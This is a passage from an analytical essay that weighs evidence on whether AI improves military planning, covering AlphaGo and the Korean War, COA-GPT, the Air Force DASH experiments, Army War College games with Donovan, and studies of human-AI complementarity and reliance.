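Johnson uses Boyd's loop, as do Goldfarb and Lindsay, but they disagree about its "orient" step. Goldfarb and Lindsay count it as prediction, which AI is making easier, while Johnson thinks it is the part AI cannot do. Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly they define the word. Recognising a tank column in a photograph is prediction. Judging that the column matters less than the fuel depot behind it requires a view of what the enemy wants and what one's own side is trying to achieve, and Johnson counts that as orientation too. A machine might be very good at recognising targets and still need a person to decide which of them matter, given those aims.

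### Move 37 and the 38th parallel

In the second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake. Move 37 was in a part of the board where professionals would not have thought of playing. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the odds of a human choosing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game.

The program's designers first trained a network on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict their moves. The program then played against versions of itself and adjusted its play according to who won. A second network learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position, and during a game the program used both networks to search through likely continuations. It predicted that an expert would almost certainly not play move 37, but played it because its search rated the move higher than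 the usual ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a system trained on past examples can only repeat them.

But AlphaGo had everything on Kahneman's list. In Go, the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a score, so the program could try an odd idea and find out whether it worked. Even so, opponents can find gaps in what such programs have learned. Military Strategy Magazine recounts how an amateur beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by slowly building a large loop of stones while distracting it in a corner. The same article describes U.S. marines who did somersaults and hid under cardboard boxes to get past a system trained to detect people. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect any capable enemy to respond to a machine that solves one problem well by presenting it with a different problem.

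The Korean War offers a comparison because its first months included both a brilliant move and a dispute about the war's purpose. By August 1950 the North Korean army had driven American and South Korean forces into a corner of the peninsula around Pusan. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, wanted to land far behind the enemy at Inchon, a port with sea walls and roughly thirty-foot tides. Naval officers and the Joint Chiefs of Staff seriously doubted the plan. The landing on 15 September succeeded, and the North Korean army collapsed within weeks.

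The Inchon landing is probably as close as a real campaign will come to AlphaGo's move 37. The aim was clear, experts disliked the idea, and it worked. A machine could plausibly have proposed the landing and checked the tides and the timing of the landing craft. It could not have reliably predicted the result by simulating the landing, because the result depended on how many defenders were there and how fast others could arrive. To estimate those, it would have needed the same intelligence reports that MacArthur had.

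The next decision was whether to cross the 38th parallel, the old border, and unite Korea by force. China had warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would fight if American troops crossed, but officials in Washington thought it was bluffing. In October, MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. In late November, a huge Chinese offensive drove the UN forces back. Better prediction would have helped a great deal. Interpreting the warning required abduction, and people did it badly. A machine might have ranked a sincere threat as the most likely explanation, or it might have picked up the officials' view from the reports they gave it.

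But no forecast could have settled how much a united Korea was worth. After the defeat, MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China, while Truman wanted to keep it limited. Truman dismissed him in April 1951. They disagreed partly about predictions, such as whether the Soviet Union would join in, and partly about how much they were willing to sacrifice. A program that simulated the campaign ten thousand times would have needed one of them to specify which outcomes counted as victories.

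### Which objections will last

Johnson limits his case to "narrow" AI (systems built for one task) and grants that an artificial general intelligence could in principle complete Boyd's whole loop without people. He wrote in 2022, and the language models of 2025 and 2026 are not narrow in his sense, whether or not they count as general. One model can draft an order, write a program, read a photograph and answer questions about a document that did not exist when its training ended. His description of algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated" fits them poorly, except that most models learn little that lasts from being used. Yesterday's fight can inform their output only if someone describes it in their input or retrains them.

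The claim that machines cannot do abduction is also dated, at least for the part that involves thinking up explanations. Given the silent guns, the quiet radios and the departing villagers, a current model will readily list several possible explanations and suggest what a patrol should look for to tell them apart. It is less clear whether the model can rank them well when the enemy is trying to deceive it. *LLMs for theory-building*, a post in the programmer's newsletter Squishy Computer, gives a reason for doubt that fits the Go case. It argues that induction can simulate abduction by producing a great many attempts until one passes a test, which is why AI has advanced fastest in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. The newsletter is a personal one and proves little by itself, but its point about checking is sound. Nobody can check an explanation of the enemy's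 silence in this way before the battle.

So the second premise is plausible in principle where a commander needs more options or explanations, and experimenters have begun to measure how good these are in practice. Experience at the Army War College is less encouraging about other needs. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and his colleague Chase Metcalf draw on many war games to conclude that AI excels at control, processing data and speeding up staff work, but cannot master the art of command. War games played with the systems of one period cannot show that AI will never master it.

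The most radical of the objections that would apply to any AI, however advanced, is that computers never understand anything. Military Strategy Magazine sets out a version by the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His replies make sense to the people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle held that a computer is in the same position, and philosophers have argued over this for decades. Even if he is right, the point matters less to a commander than it seems, because AlphaGo did not have to understand Go to find move 37. Bishop also claims that such machines will always be prone to absurd mistakes. This matters more, but it concerns how often they fail, which armies can measure.

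The lack of examples and the cunning of the enemy are also permanent problems, but they affect people as much as machines. No living general has fought a nuclear war, and the Germans deceived Gamelin. These problems are reasons to expect less insight from both people and machines, but they don't justify preferring human insight.

The objection about payoffs, by contrast, does not depend on what a machine can do. A language model can already argue well for valuing the river crossing at 200 casualties rather than 100, and its reasons may one day be better than the general's. But the general has the right to choose that number because a government gave him that authority and can take it away, as Truman did with MacArthur. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), an Army War College monograph, accordingly attributes advantage to systems that "preserve responsibility" and "expose uncertainty"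 rather than to replacing judgement with faster computation. The Press notes that it wrote the foreword with AI assistance.

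## Plans written by AI, tested against human planners

In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) described what they believed was the first use of a large language model in military planning. Students at the U.S. Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting were designing peacetime operations to deter an adversary across a region. Scale AI, where Tadross worked, built them an experimental model called Hermes and loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic writing on deterrence. The students asked it about regional economies, election dates and how an adversary uses its submarines. The organisers logged the questions and talked to the students, but report no scores and no comparison with plans made without Hermes. They thought the model helped, especially with enemy doctrine, and noted that such models tend to struggle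 with distances and counting.

Experiments have since produced figures on the second premise, that AI relieves the limit on what planners can think through. Some of these figures strongly favour AI, but they measure less than they seem to.

### How a language model drafts a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planning system built at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and publishes its instructions, so a reader can follow how it turns a mission into an order. Goecks and Waytowich put everything the model needed into the text it received before answering, a technique called in-context learning, rather than retraining it.

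1. *Standing instructions.* The researchers tell the model that it assists military commanders and give it a few sentences of doctrine, such as the names of the six forms of manoeuvre. They allow it two commands. A unit can move to a point and attack whatever it meets on the way, or it can attack one particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must receive a command.
2. *Mission.* The staff enters the task in plain words: cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all enemy forces, and seize an objective in the top right corner of the map.
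3. *Map.* The terrain arrives as text, with a river running north to south and four named bridges with their coordinates. A second version of the system also takes a satellite picture with the units marked on it.
4. *Forces.* A list gives the type and position of each of the 16 friendly and 17 enemy units.
5. *Draft.* Within seconds the model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, produces a name, a short explanation and a command for each friendly unit.
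6. *Guidance.* Software draws the plan as arrows on a map. The commander types corrections in ordinary language, and the model writes a new version.
7. *Simulation.* Once the commander approves, software turns the commands into orders in a simulated battle, plays it several times and reports the score and the losses.

The instructions also require the model to explain why each COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that Marine planners use. But the model can write an explanation without checking that it is true. For example, it can write that the tanks will reach a bridge in time without calculating whether they will. The real check in COA-GPT is the simulation, which runs after a person has approved the plan.

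Goecks and Waytowich simulated the battle in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, adapted so that its units behave roughly like tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers played each plan ten times. A human expert fought the same battle 15 times. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below the expert on average. Even without human corrections, the text-only version scored higher than earlier AI programs, one of which had needed 112,000 practice battles.

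This is a good result for plans written in seconds, but the test did not really compare planners. The expert steered units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start and could not change it. The researchers think this may be why its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. On the other hand, the system scored best after two rounds of human correction, and the second round supplied much of the plan. In that round, a person told the model to send only the scout to one named bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy's two artillery units. The model also had the exact position of every enemy unit, which no commander has.

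### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has run tests with trained military personnel, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It held three two-week sprints in Las Vegas in 2025, in which programmers, mostly from private companies, built software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The Air Force divides the whole command process into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each sprint covered one part of that process.

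The first was about working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable when, for example, there is a target to strike or a unit to resupply. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Part of the gain may be due to practice, since the runs without the software came first.

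The second sprint, in July 2025, covered choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff had produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software generated options at 400 times the human rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave DefenseScoop different figures, saying that recommendations came sixteen times faster and that there were thirty times as many. Claude added that not all the AI's options were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the type of sensor needed in particular weather. Such errors take time and expertise to find. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests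 Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release a few days earlier.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Ohlund put the share of valid recommendations from one company at about 70 percent. At that rate, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and an officer would need five hours to check all 300 at a minute each. The tools ranked their options, so in practice an officer would look only at the top few. The accuracy of the ranking therefore matters more than the number of options, but the published figures do not cover it.

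The second sprint did offer some support for the hope that AI gives commanders more options. One battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A program with data on every service's equipment is not limited by that habit and can suggest options that staffs often miss, even if finding them takes only modest imagination.

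### What the 97 percent measured

The third sprint, in September 2025, came closest to a test of planning. American, Canadian and British personnel and the AI tools each had to produce courses of action for the same sorts of problem. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged. Others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

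The Air Force published the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, in January 2026. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", and that the best of them reached "97% viability and tactical validity". Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options counted as viable and tactically valid.

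So the 90 percent refers to speed and the 97 percent to quality. Some later reports mixed them up. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying an article in Defense Express, gave the AI as 97 percent faster with 90 percent of its proposals acceptable. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* supports the official version, since Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, also described the 90 percent as a gain in speed. Another 90 percent comes from the second sprint. Ohlund said that a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its validity from about 70 to more than 90 percent, which is an estimate of what a better program would have done. (The speed figures do not quite agree with each other either. Going from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95 percent of the time, but nothing important depends on the difference.)

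A 2026 article in War on the Rocks explains "viable" as, essentially, whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the forces available. A viable plan need not be the best one, or even a good one. General Gamelin's failed plan of 1940 would probably have passed, since his divisions had the fuel and the roads to reach Belgium, and most of them got there. A planner could also earn a perfect viability score by proposing the same safe, obvious plan every time.

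The comparison also set the best AI tool against the typical human crew. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools, but the Air Force gave a score only for the winning tool and none for the best human crew. Neither the official account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the number of plans or identifies the judges, so the true gap is hard to estimate. But the reported gap of 49 points is large, and selecting the best tool probably doesn't explain all of it.

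Ohlund told Breaking Defense about other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and outside their normal training, giving them one hour to solve problems involving several services. Most knew air operations, and one junior participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks are classified, they worked with unfamiliar stand-ins. Both sides received about 20 pages to read beforehand, ranging from the commander's intent to tables of missile and jammer performance, and the humans often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the 97 percent tool had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form its program could use.

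The stress weakens the result less than the other two do. Wars are stressful, and the case for AI rests largely on how staffs perform under pressure, so a tool that can keep track of 20 pages when tired people can't has a real advantage. The unfamiliar problems weaken the result more, because the 48 percent probably reflects that afternoon's problems more than human planning in general. If half the plans trained officers produced were regularly unworkable, the Air Force would have noticed long before 2025.

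The prepared data matter most, because the timing began only after the company had finished its preparation. In a war, reports arrive late and in different formats, and somebody has to turn them into clean tables before the tool can use them. A small version of this problem appeared in the second sprint, when some tools failed to recognise a particular kind of message. An air force could do much of the work in advance by standardising its data, and software may take over more of the rest. Until then, the tool saves time overall only if it shortens planning by more than the preparation takes.

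The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. With weather mostly missing, the kind of error that Claude described in the second sprint's tools had less chance to appear. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

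If the gain in speed carried over to the brigade with 8 hours to plan, which is a generous assumption, drafting courses of action would take a minute instead of an hour and a half, and the war game could last three and a half hours instead of two. The staff could then finish three of its six games. To finish all six, it would need software that also speeds up the games, and the sprint did not test that.

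In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. The first identified and categorised what had appeared, the second matched it with suitable forces, and the third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and gave no viability scores.

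### Donovan at the Army War College

Experiments at the Army War College went worse. They used Donovan, a general assistant, whereas the DASH companies wrote programs for one narrow job. The version the College used in July 2025 ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Wilcox and Pfaff describe the May 2025 game, in which Donovan could neither calculate nor reason about geography. When asked for a movement time, it guessed an answer from its data. It also kept no useful memory of earlier rounds unless a user managed this for it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, cite the same three deficits, but their own evidence comes from two other events in July 2025.

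In 2024, Barry and Wilcox had praised an AI adviser for working out how long a battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, but Donovan proved unreliable at this kind of calculation. Jensen and Tadross had noticed the trouble with distances and counting in 2023, also in a Scale AI product. The fault looks fixable, since a language model can pass a calculation to a route planner and report the answer. Donovan did not improve partly because the Pentagon programme that paid for its licences could not pay Scale AI to fix the problems the players found. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has already advanced.

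On 18 July, officers on a staff course played a game about the Pacific. One team had Donovan and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the team discovered only thirty minutes into play. Even then, one member objected that "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. The team's deference to the software is a matter of automation bias, but the plan itself also failed on the point that the DASH judges scored, whether a plan could work with the forces available. The best DASH tool had clean tables of forces and fuel to work from, which may explain much of the difference.

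The other event, on 1 July, was a crisis exercise in which student strategists proposed a U.S. response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Nothing in the scenario pointed to it, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from the omission that such a model cannot reason abductively. The episode is too weak to support that conclusion. People have written a great deal about China and Taiwan, so the subject was not new to the model, and the students missed it too. The article does not report anyone asking Donovan what the students had left out. The episode shows that an AI assistant may miss the same things as its users when they never ask about them. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence from the two games anecdotal.

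### An enemy who adapts

In the COA-GPT test, the enemy guarded three river crossings from fixed positions, and its one air unit flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich proposed changing this in future work, and some later researchers have tried, though most of their systems are still laboratory projects. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes AI designs that follow doctrine through the whole planning cycle as largely unexplored.

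In *IFPV* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues at Zhengzhou University in China divide the planning among several language-model agents. One looks for routes, another assesses the situation, another writes the plan, and the last checks it against hard limits such as ammunition. In simulation, this arrangement raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the cost of operations by 41.7 percent compared with a single model that writes the whole plan in one step.

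The researchers argue that testing a plan against a scripted enemy can become "one-sided target-shooting", so they built an opponent that predicts where the attacker's most important units will go and moves its defences and fire accordingly. Its "suppression rate" was on average 31.8 percent higher than that of a conventional, rule-based opponent. A plan that does well against a script may therefore do noticeably worse against an enemy that anticipates it. However, the attacking side has to carry out its plan exactly as written. The researchers compared AI with AI, and no human staff took part.

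*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much cruder method. The researchers generated 50 artificial scenarios and kept one side's plan fixed. That side won 46 of the 50 simulated battles (92 percent) when the enemy replied with a single randomly drawn plan, and 41 (82 percent) when the enemy could draw eight plans and use the best. The planners were simple random programs, the scores came from formulas that the researchers wrote, and the study tested no language model or human. The numbers have no meaning outside the benchmark, but, as one would expect, a plan looks better when it is tested against only one enemy reply.

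*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a tool in development at the U.S. Army Cyber Institute that simulates a squad's attack over the real terrain and trains software to find a good way to carry it out. Because the software learns by fighting, Corbett must also decide what counts as winning. He wants the tool to produce a plan within six hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. The simulated squad of about ten soldiers can follow a route its leader has drawn but cannot send anyone ahead to scout. Corbett plans to study the tool with leaders but has not yet done so.

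When the mission is to destroy an enemy squad, Corbett's program earns 5 points for eliminating the squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and loses 0.50 for each friendly death. If these simply add up, a fight that kills all ten enemies and nine of the ten friendly soldiers scores 5 points, though a squad leader would call it a disaster. Corbett could easily change the numbers, but somebody has to choose them, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that kind of judgement to stay scarce. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that tuning such systems for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the errors of attrition warfare.

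None of these tests has compared AI plans with those of a competent human staff against an enemy who adapts. The DASH scores record whether a plan could work, but not how it fared once an opponent responded. The newer simulations have opponents that respond but no human planners. The War College games involved people but were single, unscored events. The Air Force may be moving towards such a test. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund on a later experiment in 2026 that drew on game theory, and on a move from "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The account gives no scores for the plans.

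A capable enemy would respond to each plan and also study many of them for habits, as the amateur who beat one of the strongest Go programs did. If it had a similar language model, it could enter the same map and a guess at the commander's mission, then prepare first for the plans the model produced. A plan might still be scored as viable even if any well-informed staff could predict it.

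## How planners perform with AI help

The third premise is that commanders benefit from AI by using its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. This needs separate evidence, because software can write good plans without improving the decisions of the people who read them.

Researchers compare a human-machine team with two baselines. The lower one is the person working without AI. The higher one is the person or the machine alone, whichever does better, and a team that beats it shows complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as the team making smaller errors than either the person or the machine alone on the same problems. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call complementarity a central promise of keeping a human in the loop.

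The argument needs only the lower baseline, since it compares commanders who have AI with commanders who don't. The higher baseline matters for the choice Lacey poses between commanders supervising the machine and machines fighting the opening battles alone. If teams usually perform worse than the machine alone, commanders need a reason other than performance to keep supervising it, such as responsibility for the result.

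### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose that a staff officer has to choose among several crossing sites, that one of them is the right choice, and that an AI recommends one. How often the team gets it right depends on four numbers:

- *a* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are correct.
- *h* is how often the officer finds the right answer after rejecting the AI's.
- *r* is the share of correct recommendations that the officer accepts.
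- *w* is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer accepts.

When the AI is right, the team is right if the officer accepts the advice, or sets it aside, works through the problem and arrives at the same site anyway. When the AI is wrong, the team is right only if the officer rejects the advice and then finds the right site. Together these give:

team accuracy = a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h

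In an invented example, the AI is right 80 percent of the time (a = 0.8), the officer is right 60 percent of the time (h = 0.6), and the officer accepts 90 percent of the correct advice (r = 0.9). If the officer also accepts 90 percent of the wrong advice, the team scores 0.768 + 0.012 = 0.78, which is well above the officer alone but below the AI alone. If the officer accepts only 30 percent of the wrong advice, the team scores 0.768 + 0.084 = 0.852, more than either alone. The software and the officer's skill at choosing sites are the same in both cases, and only the officer's ability to spot bad advice differs.

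Trust alone cannot produce that gain. If an officer accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, r equals w and the formula simplifies to ra + (1 − r)h, a weighted average of the AI's score and the officer's. More trust moves the average towards the AI's score but cannot lift it above the higher of the two scores. An officer who accepted everything would score 0.8, slightly more than the one who scored 0.78 by rejecting a tenth of the advice more or less at random. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count accepting all advice as appropriate reliance, even where it raises the score, because the users are merely complying.

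Earlier work supports this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, the team's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent, depending on which third of the advice people reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by relying on AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. In one experiment it examines, the overall level of reliance was not the main source of loss.

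The formula also shows why complementarity is harder to achieve with a better AI. A team beats the AI only if the officer corrects wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice and then get the answer wrong. In the example, rejecting correct advice lowers the team's accuracy by 0.032, and correcting wrong advice raises it by 0.084. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95 percent and the officer behaves exactly as before, the loss grows to 0.038 and the gain shrinks to 0.021, because there are fewer errors to correct. The team then scores 0.933, worse than the AI alone.

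The formula is simplified in that it uses one value of h throughout, though a problem the AI gets wrong may well be harder for the officer too. It also assumes one right answer, and leaves out the possibility that a staff and an AI working together may produce a COA that neither would have written alone.

### What experiments outside the military have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI outscored people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But people working with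 AI scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Teams did worse than the better partner (−0.27) in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but somewhat better (+0.19) in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the gain there was not statistically significant, though the difference between the two kinds of task was. In military planning, drafting a COA is a creation task, while comparing COAs and approving one are decision tasks. If the pattern carried over, AI would help a staff more with drafting COAs than with choosing among them.

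The relative strength of the partners made a larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Two experiments in the data, with the same design and kind of participants, show the contrast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial of doctors that shows it with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors' figures are median diagnostic reasoning scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

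| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Diagnosing patients (2024) | 74 | 92 | 76 |

The doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them by 18 points. They would have done better by copying its answers, so they probably relied on it too little. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is a guess, but it fits the formula, in which a team needs both a high h and a low w.

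Military planning is hard to match to one row of the table. In the Air Force's third sprint, the best AI tool far outscored the crews, which would put planning in the same row as the doctors. At the Army War College, the AI tool Donovan could not calculate a movement time, so the officers should have been the stronger partner, like the people classifying birds. One team still followed Donovan's faulty plan.

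Those 106 experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, a larger shortfall than in 2024. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 if eight unusual ones are left out. Stronger models have therefore not made complementarity common, though the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which are slow to appear, and many of the models in it are probably out of date.

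AI agents did nearly all the work of this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing model from a different company agreed with 83 percent of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading. The researchers describe these checks as small. They found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

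The newer analysis found that teams did better, by both baselines, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which could inform how a staff organises itself. The 2024 analysis included only three such experiments, too few for a firm conclusion. The new finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It still makes sense, because an officer who does the part that people do better has fewer chances to overrule the machine wrongly.

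*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found a favourable result in stock control. People who received orders drafted by a language model and then made the final decision scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, people without the model or the model without people, scored 0.484, so the combined score was about 10 percent higher. All three arrangements began with a recommendation from a conventional optimisation program. This experiment is the closest of these to a supply officer's work. It also comes close to Kahneman's conditions for trustworthy intuition, since someone who orders too much stock soon finds out.

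*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining human and model predictions of how new business ventures would turn out. Combining the forecasts of the best human expert with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave results no better than the model's alone, and no other pairing of a person with a model helped either. A military staff would discuss a case with the model, but the researchers only merged the forecasts afterwards, with no discussion between expert and model.

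### Errors that people and machines share

Combining two forecasts helps little if both go wrong in the same cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much shared error a person can afford. In their model the person and the AI each see the truth blurred by some error. Someone who knew exactly how reliable the AI was could profit from any new information in its output. A commander with a new system rarely knows this, and then needs to be sure that

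γ < δ × n

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person thinks possible, and γ is the highest covariance between the AI's errors and the person's own. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. The share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise is n. As a hypothetical example, suppose δ is 0.5. A mediocre forecaster with n = 0.4 can safely use the AI if γ is below 0.2. For an excellent forecaster with n = 0.1, the limit is 0.05. The better the commander, the more the AI's mistakes have to differ from the commander's own before its advice is sure to help.

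Byun and Wilder then compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting questions and social science experiments, and found that the errors overlapped. Telling the model to look for factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. This is plausible, since these systems learn from what people have written. The War College exercise in which neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan may be a small example of such overlap. The more an AI reasons like the staff, the more often it will agree with them, and that agreement may reassure a commander more than it should.

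### How well cadets reject wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often future officers follow wrong advice. The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Military Academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture gave enough information to expose wrong advice from the AI, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time. The rate was 18.2 percent for 702 young people with university experience from nine countries, who took the same test in 2022.

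That is close to w in the formula, except that it leaves out cadets who had made the AI's mistake before they saw its advice. The study does not give a usable value for r. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of 516 rounds, but 516 is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with an AI adviser (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 percent of them with AI). The count must therefore include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

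They suspect that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' lower rate, but say they cannot prove it. The task is also much simpler than planning, because an aircraft's wing shape is visible, while the evidence that a COA will fail may not exist until the enemy reacts.

### Marine students and a tool they could ignore

Three military trials used a language model in planning work. None of them scored plans made with AI against plans made without it, so they are better evidence of how officers use AI than of how much it helps.

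The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of the five planning exercises it ran in the 2024–2025 academic year. Chapa and Cantu (2025), a faculty member and a graduate of the college, report the results in *Human-Machine Planning*. Their evidence is student surveys and the vendor's record of how often students used the tool. Students used it mostly in mission analysis and much less in later steps. The few who kept using it rated its answers more highly.

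Chapa and Cantu suggest that this was a self-selected group that got better results by persisting. Practice may have taught those students to ask better questions. But students who happened to get good answers early also had more reason to continue than those who got poor ones. Either explanation would produce the same pattern. The ratings also came from the students themselves. A college could separate the two explanations by requiring randomly chosen students to use the tool at every step and having instructors grade all the plans without knowing which students had used it.

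Students were also keener on the tool when they worked outside their own field. An artillery officer working as a supply or information planner was much more eager to use it, because he expected the tool's basic knowledge of an unfamiliar field to be more reliable than its advanced knowledge of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students held posts that matched their training, and they often found the tool's answers redundant.

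His reasoning is sensible, and beginners have the most to gain from the tool. But they are also the least able to notice a wrong answer, so w is probably highest where students used the tool most. An artillery officer would see at once that a model had the range of a howitzer wrong, but he might not notice that its figure for a tank battalion's daily fuel was off by half.

The students often turned to each other instead of the tool, and many who were eager at first gave up in frustration because they did not know how to get useful output from it. Chapa and Cantu therefore want planning teams to check their work against AI output at fixed points, including when they compare courses of action. This would increase the use of AI, but whether it improved the plans would depend on how well the teams sorted the output. Chapa and Cantu acknowledge that the college never measured success by the quality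 of the plans.

### A brigade that talked its order into shape

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, one of the Army's main exercise grounds. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the experience for the Modern War Institute. In the twelfth hour of planning, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a program transcribed him and the officers who added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format.

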